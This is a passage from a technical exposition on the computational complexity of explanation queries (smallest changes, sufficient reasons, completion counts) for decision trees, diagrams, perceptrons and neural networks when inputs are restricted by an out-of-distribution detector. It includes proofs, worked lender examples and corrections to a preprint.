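If the class of detectors includes one that accepts every input, the bound for the classifier follows immediately, because with that detector the restricted query is the same as the ordinary one.

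The bound for the detector takes more work to prove. Suppose we want to explain the decision g(x) of a model g from the detector's class, but our algorithm only explains classifiers over contexts. We construct an input for that algorithm as follows.

1. The classifier f accepts x and rejects every other input.
2. The detector π accepts exactly the inputs on which g's decision differs from g(x). If g(x) = 0, this is g itself. If g(x) = 1, it is the negation of g.
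3. The input to explain is still x, and any extra argument, such as k, stays the same.

An input y reverses f's decision whenever y ≠ x, and it is in the context whenever g(y) ≠ g(x). Since g(y) ≠ g(x) implies y ≠ x, y does both exactly when g(y) ≠ g(x). The restricted query about f and π is therefore the same as the ordinary query about g.

For example, let g be the lender's original rule, x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), and let x = (1, 1, 1). The detector accepts the five kinds of applicant that the rule refuses, and the classifier accepts only (1, 1, 1). The set {1} is a contrastive reason because (0, 1, 1) is in the context and the classifier rejects it. The set {1, 2} is a sufficient reason because the two inputs that match x on features 1 and 2, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are both outside the context. Both answers are the same for the lender's rule over all inputs.

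The construction counts completions that reverse the decision. We can instead count the accepted completions in the context by using the classifier that rejects x and accepts everything else.

### What the classes must be able to express

The proof requires the classifier's class to contain, for every input x, a model that accepts only x, and the detector's class to contain the negation of each of its models. We must be able to build both kinds of model in polynomial time.

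FBDDs, perceptrons and MLPs all meet both conditions. To accept x and no other input, an FBDD can test the n features in a chain and reject at the first mismatch. A perceptron can do the same with weight 1 for each feature that is 1 in x, weight −1 for each feature that is 0, and a bias of minus the number of 1s in x. Its total is then 0 at x and falls by 1 for each feature that differs. To negate an FBDD, we swap the labels of its leaves. To negate a perceptron or an MLP with whole-number weights, we replace the final total t with −t − 1.

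The preprint swaps the two conditions in its statement of the theorem. As printed, the theorem requires the classifier's class to allow negation and the detector's class to contain the models that accept a single input. The paragraph before the theorem and the proof in the appendix state the conditions correctly. The printed version is false unless P = NP. If the only classifiers are the two constant ones, which are each other's negations, and the detectors are MLPs, both printed conditions hold. No change to the input can reverse a constant decision, so every query about these classifiers is trivial over any context, but the same queries about MLPs are hard.

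### The explained input is outside the context

In this construction, x is never in the context, because g(x) can't differ from itself. Every sufficient reason is therefore vacuous, meaning that none of its completions are in the context. The definitions of Amir and colleagues allow vacuous reasons, but we saw that these can be absurd. A definition that requires x to be in the context would rule out every instance that the proof uses.

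Letting the detector accept x as well fixes this. It changes no answers, since x is not an input with the opposite decision. Now x is the only in-distribution input that matches a sufficient reason, so the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set of features that distinguishes x from every other in-distribution input.

We can make an MLP detector accept one more input, x, because MLPs can compute "or". In a decision tree, x ends at a rejecting leaf. We replace that leaf with a chain that tests the features not yet tested on the path and accepts only if they all match x. In an FBDD with sharing, other paths may reach the same leaf, so we first make a separate copy of x's path, whose other branches lead back into the old diagram. Copying the path and adding the chain adds at most n test nodes to the detector.

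The repair can fail for perceptrons. In the lender example, the detector would have to accept (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and reject (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). No perceptron can do this. Both pairs add up to (2, 1, 1), so a perceptron's totals for the two inputs have the same sum in each pair, but that sum would have to be non-negative for the accepted pair and negative for the rejected pair.

This gap matters little, because the bound tells us nothing useful about smallest changes and smallest sufficient reasons, which are easy to find for perceptrons, and for counting we can use the knapsack problem directly. Let the detector be the perceptron that accepts selections too large for the knapsack, and let x be the selection of every item. If x fits, every selection does. Otherwise x is in the context, and the number of other inputs in the context is one less than the number of selections that do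 not fit.

### When the detector is a neural network

Amir and colleagues combine the lower bounds with Barceló and colleagues' results on MLPs to find the exact complexity of the three main queries when the detector is an MLP.

| Query | FBDD, all inputs | FBDD, MLP detector | Perceptron, all inputs | Perceptron, MLP detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
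| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With an MLP detector, FBDDs and perceptrons have the same complexity as MLPs on every query, so neither keeps its advantages over the other. Checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason also has the abstract form, so it goes from being in P to being coNP-complete for both classes.

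Complexity increases most for finding smallest sufficient reasons of perceptrons, which we could do by sorting weights when we considered all inputs. Counting for perceptrons stays #P-complete, but it becomes harder in two ways not shown in the table. Small weights no longer make it easy, and approximation becomes as hard as it is for MLPs. For example, the lender's rule at the start of this section is a perceptron with a single non-zero weight, but counting its refusals in the context amounts to #SAT.

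### Why the complexity stops at that of MLPs

Adding an MLP detector to an MLP classifier f doesn't move any of these queries into a harder complexity class, because we can compile the two models into one network h. As in Gorji and Rubin's reduction, h agrees with f inside the context and outputs f(x) on every other input. An input then reverses h's decision exactly when it is in the context and reverses f's decision, so an ordinary query about h answers the restricted query about f.

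This also works when f is a perceptron or an FBDD, because both can be written as MLPs. A perceptron is an MLP with no intermediate units. For an FBDD, we can use one ReLU unit per branch, which outputs 1 if the input's path follows that branch and 0 otherwise. If v is 1 when the path reaches a node that tests xᵢ and 0 otherwise, the units for the node's xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ = 0 branches compute relu(v + xᵢ − 1) and relu(v − xᵢ). The value of v at any later node is the sum of the outputs for the branches that lead into it.

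To combine f and π, we need their decisions as 0 or 1. If a model has integer weights and its final total is t, then relu(t + 1) − relu(t) is 1 when t is at least 0 and 0 when t is negative. The combined network for an approval accepts when f(y) + 1 − π(y) ≥ 1, and the one for a refusal accepts when f(y) + π(y) ≥ 2. Each combined network is slightly larger than the two models together.

The published proof instead uses a theorem by Ronald Fagin that connects logical formulas with complexity classes. It relies on the claim that the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in a query determines the class for which the query is complete. This isn't true in general, because the smallest-change query with k fixed at 0 has the same pattern as the general one, but its answer is always no. The theorem being proved assumes that we already know the query's complexity for MLPs, so compiling the two models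 is enough to prove it.

The theorem as stated is too broad because it also covers any pair of classes in which one is the class of MLPs. The queries are trivial if the detectors are MLPs but the classifiers are all constant, or if the classifiers are MLPs but the only detector rejects everything. This does not affect the cases in the table, because they meet the conditions of the lower bounds.

### Classifiers with short reasons

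A classifier that accepts a single input is unusual, but finding smallest changes and counting remain hard even for a one-test tree, as the example at the start of this section shows. For smallest sufficient reasons, the choice of classifier matters. With "approve if x₁", the set {1} is sufficient over every context, so the only remaining question is whether the empty set is also sufficient. With an MLP detector, this question is coNP-complete, which is easier than Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

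The same reasoning applies to any shallow decision tree. The features on an input's path form a sufficient reason over any context. If no path has more than d tests, a smallest sufficient reason has at most d features, and we can find one by checking every set of fewer than d features. With 60 features and d = 6, there are about 6 million such sets, and each takes one call to a SAT solver. For any fixed d, the number of calls is polynomial, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ. The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness in the table therefore requires classifiers with long reasons. For example, if a classifier accepts only x, its only sufficient reason for x over all inputs contains every feature.

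### Must a detector be more complex than a classifier?

The table matters in practice if people pair simple classifiers with complex detectors, which Amir and colleagues expect to happen often. In their running example, a decision tree distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. The detector has to distinguish images of either digit from every other possible image, which may require a deep generative network.

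They also describe out-of-distribution detection as computationally hard, citing an earlier version of *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). But that paper studies the statistical question of whether a learning algorithm that sees only in-distribution examples can approach the lowest error its class of detectors allows, for every possible distribution of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. It does not bound running time or compare detectors with classifiers.

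Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn such a detector if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs may overlap. Suppose they never overlap, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the detector only has to separate the two kinds. Then, under mild conditions, learning is possible exactly when the class of candidate detectors contains every accept-or-reject function on the inputs, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. They conclude that a detector for the general case needs a large-capacity model.

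This theorem does little to support the premise. A large enough decision tree can also represent every function, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer networks to trees. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions on n yes/no features, so most of them take about 2ⁿ bits to describe. With 60 features, that is over 10¹⁸ bits, far too many for any practical neural network. No compact detector can therefore handle every conceivable context, but this doesn't show how complex a detector has to be for the contexts that people actually meet.

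Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study which assumptions make detection learnable. Assuming that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap isn't enough, even if the number of training examples may depend on the distribution. Detection is learnable if every out-of-distribution input is more than some fixed distance τ from every in-distribution one. It is also learnable if the inputs don't overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth density, or if the in-distribution inputs have a density and fill a convex region that contains no out-of-distribution inputs.

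Their basic method accepts an input only if the assumptions guarantee that it is in-distribution. If they assume a gap of τ, the detector accepts every input within τ of a training example. If they assume a convex region, it accepts every input in the convex hull of the training examples. Neither rule needs a neural network. Fang and colleagues likewise find that, if there is such a gap and some further conditions hold, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds in the limit of unlimited data.

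These guarantees are weaker than they look for yes/no features. Two different inputs always differ in at least one feature, so a gap of less than 1 exists automatically. But a detector that accepts only inputs less than one change away from a training example accepts only the training examples themselves. The training data would eventually include every in-distribution input, but that could take an astronomical number of examples.

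### What detectors people use

For data in tables, such as loan applications, simple methods still do well. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) lists four that remain competitive:

- k-nearest neighbours (kNN) measures the distance to the closest training examples.
- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded an input's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.
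- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data.
- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that are quickly separated from the rest.

*ICLAD* (2026) cites several empirical studies in which deep models did not consistently outperform strong classical methods on tabular data. In *MacrOData* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of datasets, deep detectors generally did worse than classical ones, mainly because they were sensitive to their settings. But foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for use on new tables, did about as well as kNN on one part of the benchmark and clearly better on 800 synthetic datasets.

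Either neural or non-neural detectors can do better, depending on the dataset. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal input. On a bank's marketing data, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them) scored 0.731, LOF scored 0.659 and Isolation Forest scored 0.617. On data about network attacks, Isolation Forest scored 0.964 and Deep SVDD, a neural detector, scored 0.940.

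The premise looks much stronger for images. According to *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), kNN outperformed earlier self-supervised detectors on images, using features computed by a pretrained deep network. The kNN rule is simple, but the detector also includes that network, so an explanation algorithm has to analyze both.

A more expressive detector isn't necessarily accurate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many detectors measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution, such as the classifier's uncertainty. They find that larger models and more data don't remove the resulting errors, and that generative models have their own fundamental limitations.

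Benchmarks may also understate how accurate a detector has to be for explanations. They test it on a sample of anomalies, whereas an algorithm for the smallest change searches all inputs for the closest one to x that the detector accepts and the classifier labels differently from x. A detector for 60 yes/no features that wrongly accepts only one in a million of all possible inputs still wrongly accepts over a trillion. If any of these are labeled differently from x and are closer to it than every genuine counterfactual, the algorithm will return one of them. A simple detector with a good benchmark score could therefore be too inaccurate for this purpose, which is perhaps a better argument for expressive detectors than the learnability theorems.

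### If a simple detector is enough

The lower bound for the detector is only as strong as the detector is hard to explain, so a detector that is easy to explain may avoid the jumps in the table. But a detector that is simple to describe or train can still be hard to explain.

With a nearest-neighbour detector, the smallest change that alters a perceptron's decision is still easy to find. Suppose the detector accepts an input if changing at most r features turns it into one of m stored examples. For each stored example a, we divide the features into those on which a and the original input x agree and those on which they differ. Flipping a feature in the first group moves us away from both x and a, while flipping one in the second moves us away from x but towards a, so the distances depend only on how many features we flip in each group. For each pair of counts, we flip the features in each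 group that push the perceptron's score most towards the other decision, and check whether the decision changes. With 1,000 stored examples and 100 features, there are at most about 2.6 million combinations to try.

Smallest sufficient reasons can still be hard to find with such a detector, even when r = 0 and the context contains only the stored examples. For each stored example with the opposite decision, a sufficient reason must then include at least one feature on which that example differs from x. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete. For perceptrons, this query is harder than the unrestricted one, which is in P, but easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete query with an MLP detector.

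Isolation Forest offers no such protection in the worst case. It averages the length of an input's path over many trees and treats a short average as a sign of an anomaly. Given a formula whose clauses have three literals each, we can build one tree per clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables and, if their values make the clause true, tests one more feature. An input's path therefore has length 4 when the clause is true and 3 when it is false. If the detector accepts only inputs with an average path length of 4, it accepts exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, so even finding an in-distribution input is as hard as SAT. Isolation Forest grows its trees at random, so it is unlikely to produce such a forest, but no efficiency guarantee can cover all possible forests unless P = NP.

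If-then rules like those Yu and colleagues extract from data have the same problem. The rule "if a and b, then c" is a clause with three literals, so a list of such rules can also encode SAT if the rules can include negated features. Each rule is easy for a person to check, but finding an input that satisfies all of them may be intractable. Small decision trees and perceptrons are more promising as detectors, although how much they help depends on the classifier.

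## When the classifier and the detector are the same kind of model

A lender that approves loans with a small decision tree could also use a small decision tree to recognise which applicants can occur. Finding the smallest change or counting completions is easy for each tree by itself, but not necessarily for the two together. An in-distribution counterfactual has to get the opposite decision from the classifier and pass the detector, and an algorithm that can find inputs with either property may be unable to find one with both.

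Amir and colleagues ask when merging the two models avoids this difficulty. They call a class of models *self-aligned* if, for any classifier f and detector π from the class and any input x, we can build a single model g from the same class in polynomial time. Every ordinary query about g and x must have the same answer as the corresponding restricted query about f, π and x. If a class is self-aligned, restricting explanations to a context doesn't move any query into a harder complexity class.

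They claim that MLPs and FBDDs are self-aligned and that perceptrons are not. The claim about MLPs is correct, and so is the claim about perceptrons if P ≠ NP. The claim about FBDDs holds for decision trees, but it fails for diagrams with sharing unless P = NP.

### What the merged model has to compute

An ordinary query about g depends only on which inputs get a different decision from x. A restricted query about f depends on which inputs get a different decision and are also in the context. We therefore need

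g(y) ≠ g(x) exactly when f(y) ≠ f(x) and π(y) = 1.

If f(x) = 0, the inputs that should reverse g's decision are those with f(y) = 1 and π(y) = 1, so we can use g = f ∧ π. If f(x) = 1, they are the inputs with f(y) = 0 and π(y) = 1, so g must be 0 on exactly these inputs, which gives g = f ∨ ¬π. Gorji and Rubin use the same two functions for logical constraints. If a class of models is closed under negation, we only need to be able to compute "and", because f ∨ ¬π is the negation of ¬f ∧ π.

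Our only choice about g is whether to swap its two outputs. The abstract query form of Amir and colleagues also covers whether a particular set S and a particular z reverse the decision. The answers for all S and z determine the inputs for which g must give a different output than it gives for x.

The lender's rule is f = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). In the context where guarantors only sign for people with a clean record, the detector rejects an applicant exactly when x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0. For the refused applicant (1, 0, 0), the merged model f ∧ π simplifies to x₁ ∧ x₂. Her bad record alone is now a sufficient reason for the refusal, and a clean record is the only single change that would get her approved.

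For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the merged model is f ∨ ¬π. It accepts the three kinds of applicant that the lender approves and also (0, 0, 1), which is outside the context. The merged model is therefore the rule "if x₂ is 1, output x₁, and otherwise output x₃". Its irreducible sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the same as for the lender's rule over this context.

### Merging neural networks and decision trees

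MLPs are self-aligned, because the construction for MLP detectors combines two networks into one that is only slightly larger than the two together.

To compute f ∧ π for two decision trees, we replace every accepting leaf of f with a copy of π. To compute f ∨ ¬π, we replace every rejecting leaf of f with a copy of π with its leaf labels swapped. Some paths may now test a feature twice. In a tree, only one path leads to each node, so the earlier test determines the result of the later one. We delete the later test and keep only the branch that matches the earlier result.

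The lender's tree has two approving leaves. An applicant reaches the first if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the second if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The detector's tree tests x₃ and accepts if it is 0. Otherwise, it tests x₂ and accepts if that is 1. Below the lender's first approving leaf, the copy of the detector accepts whatever x₃ is, because x₂ is 1. Below the second, the copy rejects, because x₃ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The result is x₁ ∧ x₂, as before.

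The numbers of leaves multiply and the depths add. A classifier with 100 leaves and a detector with 50 give a merged tree with at most 5,000 leaves, which is easily small enough for the algorithms for single trees. (Bassan and colleagues rely on the same kind of merging for ensembles of a few trees.)

We can also find the smallest change without building the merged tree. We pair each leaf of f that gives the opposite decision with each accepting leaf of π, and discard a pair if its two paths require different values for the same feature. For each remaining pair, we count the features of x that differ from the required values. The lowest count is the size of the smallest change. For the refused applicant (1, 0, 0), we discard two of the four pairs. The other two require (1, 1, 0), which takes one change, and (1, 1, 1), which takes two.

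When the detector is also a decision tree, explaining a decision tree therefore has the same complexity as it does over all inputs. Finding the smallest change, checking a sufficient reason and counting completions stay in P, and finding a smallest sufficient reason stays NP-complete.

### Why two perceptrons don't merge

The lender's rule is also a perceptron, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3 ≥ 0, and so is the detector, x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0. For the approved applicant, the merged model would have to be the rule "if x₂ is 1, output x₁, and otherwise output x₃". No perceptron can compute this rule, because it accepts (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) but rejects (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1), and we saw that a perceptron can't accept one pair and reject another with the same sum. The same argument applies if the outputs are swapped.

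This example shows, without any assumption about P and NP, that no single perceptron can answer every query about this applicant. Amir and colleagues' formal definition is looser. It lets g depend on the query's extra argument, such as the number k of permitted changes, so there might be a different perceptron for each k. They rule this out by proving that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for a perceptron with a perceptron detector. The same query is in P for a single perceptron, so a fast way to merge perceptrons would imply P = NP.

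The proof uses the subset-sum problem again, with the numbers s₁, …, sₙ and the target T. Each input y selects the numbers whose features are 1, and the two perceptrons compare the selected total with T from opposite sides:

- f(y) = 1 when s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ ≤ T
- π(y) = 1 when s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ ≥ T

The input to explain, x, has every feature set to 1. We can assume that the numbers sum to more than T, since subset-sum is trivial otherwise. Then f rejects x and π accepts it, so x is in the context. A counterfactual may change any number of features. Its total must be at most T to reverse f's decision and at least T to be in the context, so one exists exactly when some subset of the numbers sums to T.

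With the weights 3, 5, 8 and 9, the total for x is 25. If T is 14, keeping 5 and 9 and setting the other two features to 0 gives a counterfactual. If T is 15, no counterfactual exists, because no subset of the weights adds up to 15. Without the detector, two changes would be enough in either case; for example, dropping 8 and 9 leaves a total of 8.

The reduction in the preprint contains a mistake. It starts from a version of subset-sum in which exactly k numbers must be selected, and it allows at most k features to change. But the selected numbers correspond to the features that stay at 1, so the other n − k features change. With the same four weights, T = 9 and k = 1, selecting the number 9 is a solution, but keeping only that feature at 1 takes three changes, so the reduction gives the wrong answer. Allowing any number of changes avoids the mistake, and the theorem is correct.

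The reduction shows that finding an in-distribution counterfactual is hard even with no limit on its size. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-complete, since the empty set is sufficient exactly when no such counterfactual exists. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is coNP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ, but its exact complexity class is open. The same problem is open for an ensemble of two perceptrons that accepts when at least one of them does, because f ∨ ¬π is such an ensemble.

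### Small weights make the pair easy again

As with small ensembles of perceptrons, small whole-number weights remove the hardness, because we can track one running total for each model. Let wᵢ and uᵢ be the weights that f and π give to feature i. We compute D(i, a, b), the fewest changes to the first i features of x for which the weighted sum of those features is a in f and b in π. If we set feature i to v, it contributes v·wᵢ to one sum and v·uᵢ to the other, and it costs one change if v differs from xᵢ. So

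D(i, a, b) = min over v ∈ {0, 1} of [D(i − 1, a − v·wᵢ, b − v·uᵢ) + (1 if v ≠ xᵢ, otherwise 0)].

Finally, we take the pair of sums that needs the fewest changes among those for which f gives the opposite decision and π accepts.

In the example with weights 3, 5, 8 and 9, both perceptrons use the same sum, so it is enough to track one. The first feature can produce the sums 0 and 3, and the first two can produce 0, 3, 5 and 8. The third adds 11, 13 and 16, and the fourth adds 9, 12, 14, 17, 20, 22 and 25. The possible sums therefore include 14 but not 15.

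With 100 features and weights between −10 and 10, each sum can take at most 1,001 values, so the table has about 100 million entries. A similar table can count completions or check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. This makes the check fast, so finding a smallest sufficient reason is in NP.

### Why FBDDs with sharing don't merge

Amir and colleagues merge two FBDDs the same way they merge two trees, by redirecting every path that reaches an accepting leaf of f to a copy of π and then removing repeated tests. The first step works, but the second can fail. Many paths in an FBDD may lead to the same node, some with x₁ = 0 and others with x₁ = 1. If the diagram tests x₁ again below that node, we can't delete the second test, because both results are still possible. We could copy the node for each combination of earlier results, but there may be exponentially many combinations.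 The parity diagram for 20 features, for example, has only 39 test nodes but over a million paths.

A different method of merging wouldn't solve the problem. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen ways of representing Boolean functions by the operations each supports in polynomial time. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the "and" of two FBDDs as an FBDD unless P = NP. Deciding whether two FBDDs accept a common input is NP-complete, and such an algorithm would let us do it in polynomial time, because we can check in polynomial time whether a single FBDD accepts any input.

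Diagrams that may repeat tests have the opposite strengths to FBDDs. Darwiche and Marquis note that we can compute the "and" of two such diagrams by attaching one to the accepting leaf of the other, so the result is only as large as the two combined. However, it is hard to tell whether the result accepts any input. The first step of the published merging procedure produces a diagram of this kind, and the hard part is converting it back into an FBDD.

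We can prove the hardness directly with the two diagrams from the proof that global completion counts are hard to compute for FBDDs. Given a formula with m clauses of three literals each, we create one feature for each of the 3m places where a variable occurs.

1. The *clause diagram* goes through the clauses in order and tests the three features of each. As soon as it finds a true literal, it moves on to the next clause. If all three literals are false, it rejects.
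2. The *agreement diagram* goes through the variables in order and tests all the copies of each. It remembers the value of the first copy by following one of two parallel tracks, and rejects if a later copy differs. After the last copy, the two tracks meet again at the next variable.

Both diagrams test each feature at most once on any path. The clause diagram has at most 3m test nodes, and the agreement diagram has fewer than 6m. Any input that both diagrams accept gives every variable a consistent value and makes every clause true, so such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

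To turn this into a question about explanations, we use the clause diagram as the classifier and the agreement diagram as the detector. The input x has every feature set to 0, so all copies agree and x is in the context. If the classifier accepts x, setting every variable to false satisfies the formula. If it rejects x, we ask whether changing some features, with no limit on how many, can reverse the decision while keeping the input in the context. This is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

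A smaller formula, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b), shows how the detector can make more changes necessary. The classifier has four features, a₁ and b₁ for the first clause and a₂ and b₂ for the second. With all four at 0, the first clause is false, so the classifier rejects. Over all inputs, changing a₁ to 1 is enough to make both clauses true. In the context, a₂ has to change as well, because the two copies of a must agree. With longer formulas, changing the other copies to match can make another clause false, which forces further changes.

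Finding the smallest change is therefore NP-complete for an FBDD with an FBDD detector, but in P for a single FBDD. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Counting the accepted inputs in the context is #P-complete, because each such input corresponds to one satisfying assignment.

### Smallest sufficient reasons for two FBDDs

Finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. We can show this by reducing from Umans's problem, which asks whether k or fewer literals from the last term of an "or" of terms guarantee that the whole formula is true.

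The classifier rejects exactly when every term contains a false literal, which a small FBDD can check term by term. The detector is again the agreement diagram. In the input to explain, all copies of a variable agree and the last term is true. Over this context, fixing one copy of a variable fixes the others, so a reason with k features can fix at most k variables.

We must also prevent the reason from using variables that the last term doesn't mention. We replace each such variable with the parity of k + 1 new ones. A reason with at most k features leaves at least one new variable in each group free, and changing that variable changes the parity. The reason therefore can't fix the value of the original variable, so only literals from the last term can help. An FBDD needs at most two test nodes per feature to keep track of a parity, so both diagrams stay small.

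FBDDs therefore have the same complexity for all four queries with an FBDD detector as with an MLP detector. A simple FBDD classifier combined with a simple FBDD detector can still be as hard to explain as a neural network.

The incorrect claim appears in the preprint by Amir and colleagues, with its proof in the appendix. The Hebrew University's record of the October 2024 conference version lists no correction. The error doesn't affect their conclusions about decision trees, the simple classifiers in their running example.

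### Diagrams that share one order

An *ordered* diagram is an FBDD that tests the features in the same order on every path, though a path may skip some. If f and π use the same order, we can merge them by following both diagrams at once. Each node of the merged diagram stands for a pair of nodes, one from f and one from π, and tests whichever of their two features comes first in the order. If only one node in the pair tests that feature, we stay at the other node in its diagram. Every path of the merged diagram follows the common order, so no path tests a feature twice. If f has 1,000 nodes and π has 500, the merged diagram has at most 500,000.

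Ordered diagrams that share one order are therefore self-aligned. Darwiche and Marquis likewise list negation and the conjunction of two such diagrams as polynomial-time operations. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete for these diagrams, because the tree in the reduction from dominating set can test its features in a single order.

The common order is essential. The clause diagram reads the features clause by clause, while the agreement diagram reads them variable by variable. Both diagrams are ordered, so the hardness proof also applies to ordered diagrams if their orders may differ.

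Rewriting one diagram in the other's order may not be feasible. Suppose a detector has to check that 30 pairs of features agree. If the two features of each pair are next to each other in the order, 90 test nodes are enough. If the order lists the first feature of every pair before any of the second features, the diagram has to distinguish every combination of the first 30 values, which takes more than 2³⁰ nodes, over a billion.

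A common order also doesn't guarantee that we can merge a long list of diagrams, since the size may multiply at each step. Any single clause has a small ordered diagram in every order, but Darwiche and Marquis show that some formulas made of many clauses have no small FBDD. A detector made of hundreds of short if-then rules may therefore be impossible to write as one diagram of reasonable size.

### Mixed pairs can be easier than matching ones

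For perceptrons, a detector from a different class can work better than another perceptron. If the detector is a decision tree, we can find the smallest change by checking each accepting leaf. For each leaf, we first change the features on its path that don't have the required values, then flip the remaining features in order of importance to the perceptron until its decision reverses. The leaf that needs the fewest changes gives the answer.

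For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the detector's first accepting leaf requires x₃ = 0. Setting x₃ to 0 leaves the perceptron's total at 0, so it still approves, and we have to flip x₁ as well. The second leaf requires x₂ = x₃ = 1, which already holds, so flipping x₁, the applicant's income, is enough. This is the smallest in-distribution change that reverses the decision.

The same method works if the tree is the classifier and the perceptron is the detector. For each leaf that gives the opposite decision, we flip the remaining features that raise the detector's total the most.

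An FBDD may have too many paths to consider separately, so we calculate, for each node and each number of changes j, the best total that the perceptron can reach from that node with at most j changes. We first add tests with two identical branches wherever a path skips a feature, so that every path tests all n features. This increases the FBDD's size by a factor of at most about n. The method works because only the most extreme total matters, as with a single perceptron. With two FBDDs, we have no single number for comparing partial paths.

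Here are the results for the different pairs. In the last row, either model can be the classifier.

| Pair | Smallest change | Check | Smallest sufficient reason | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decision trees | P | P | NP-complete | P |
| Two ordered diagrams, common order | P | P | NP-complete | P |
| Two FBDDs | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| Two perceptrons | NP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | #P-complete |
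| A perceptron and a decision tree or FBDD | P | P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

A lender with a perceptron classifier that wants to offer in-distribution counterfactuals would thus do better with a tree as its detector than with a second perceptron, provided that a small tree can describe the context accurately. Finding smallest sufficient reasons, however, is easy for a perceptron over all inputs but NP-complete over a context that a tree defines, because the lower bound for the detector applies and the problem is already NP-complete for a single tree.

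## When restricting the inputs makes explanations easier

A detector is a short description of a context that may contain a huge number of inputs. Suppose the lender instead uses an explicit list of N past applicants from its files as the context. An algorithm can then go through the applicants one at a time, using the model only to get a decision for each, so a neural network is no harder to explain over this list than a decision tree.

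### Scanning the list

To find the smallest change, we compare x with every listed input that gets the other decision and take the one that differs from x in the fewest features. For a completion count, we count the accepted listed inputs that match x on S. To check whether S is a sufficient reason, we look for a listed input that matches x on S but gets the other decision. Each scan runs the model N times and makes about N × n comparisons, or about 600,000 comparisons for 10,000 applicants and 60 features.

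The deletion algorithm works over any context, so it finds an irreducible reason with n such checks. Cooper and Amgoud prove that, for explanations computed from a sample, a check takes about N × n steps and finding an irreducible reason takes about N × n². They note that the method also works for black-box models.

For example, suppose the lender also records whether an applicant has savings (x₄), but its model ignores this and still uses x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). The lender has files on five applicants, and we want to explain why it approved applicant A.

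| Applicant | Income | Record | Guarantor | Savings | Decision | Features that differ from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approved | – |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approved | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refused | 1, 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused | 2, 3, 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refused | 1, 2, 4 |

The refused applicant nearest to A is C, who differs in income and savings, so the smallest change that leads to refusal involves two features. Over all inputs, losing the income would be enough, but no listed applicant differs from A only in income. When only the income is fixed, the completions are A, B and D, and the lender approved two of the three.

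A sufficient reason has to distinguish A from C, D and E, so it needs at least one feature from each of the sets {1, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. The irreducible reasons are {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The smallest is {4}, which contains only savings, a feature the model does not use.

### Smallest sufficient reasons as hitting sets

This is the same hitting-set problem as for nearest-neighbour detectors, and it arises for any list. Let D(y) be the set of features on which a listed input y differs from x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from D(y) for every listed y that gets a different decision from x.

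Deciding whether x has a sufficient reason with at most k features is in NP, because we can check a proposed reason with one scan of the list. It is NP-hard because we can turn any hitting-set problem into a list. We set every feature of x to 0 and, for each set in the problem, list the input with 1s on exactly that set. We use a classifier that accepts only x, which all our model classes can represent. A group of features is then a sufficient reason for x exactly when it includes at least one member of every set.

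| Query | FBDDs, all inputs | Perceptrons, all inputs | MLPs, all inputs | Any of these, listed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete | P |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Check | P | P | coNP-complete | P |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | P |

Restricting the inputs to a list makes every query easier for MLPs. For perceptrons, it makes counting easy, but sorting the weights no longer finds a smallest sufficient reason, because how much fixing a feature helps now depends on which inputs are in the list.

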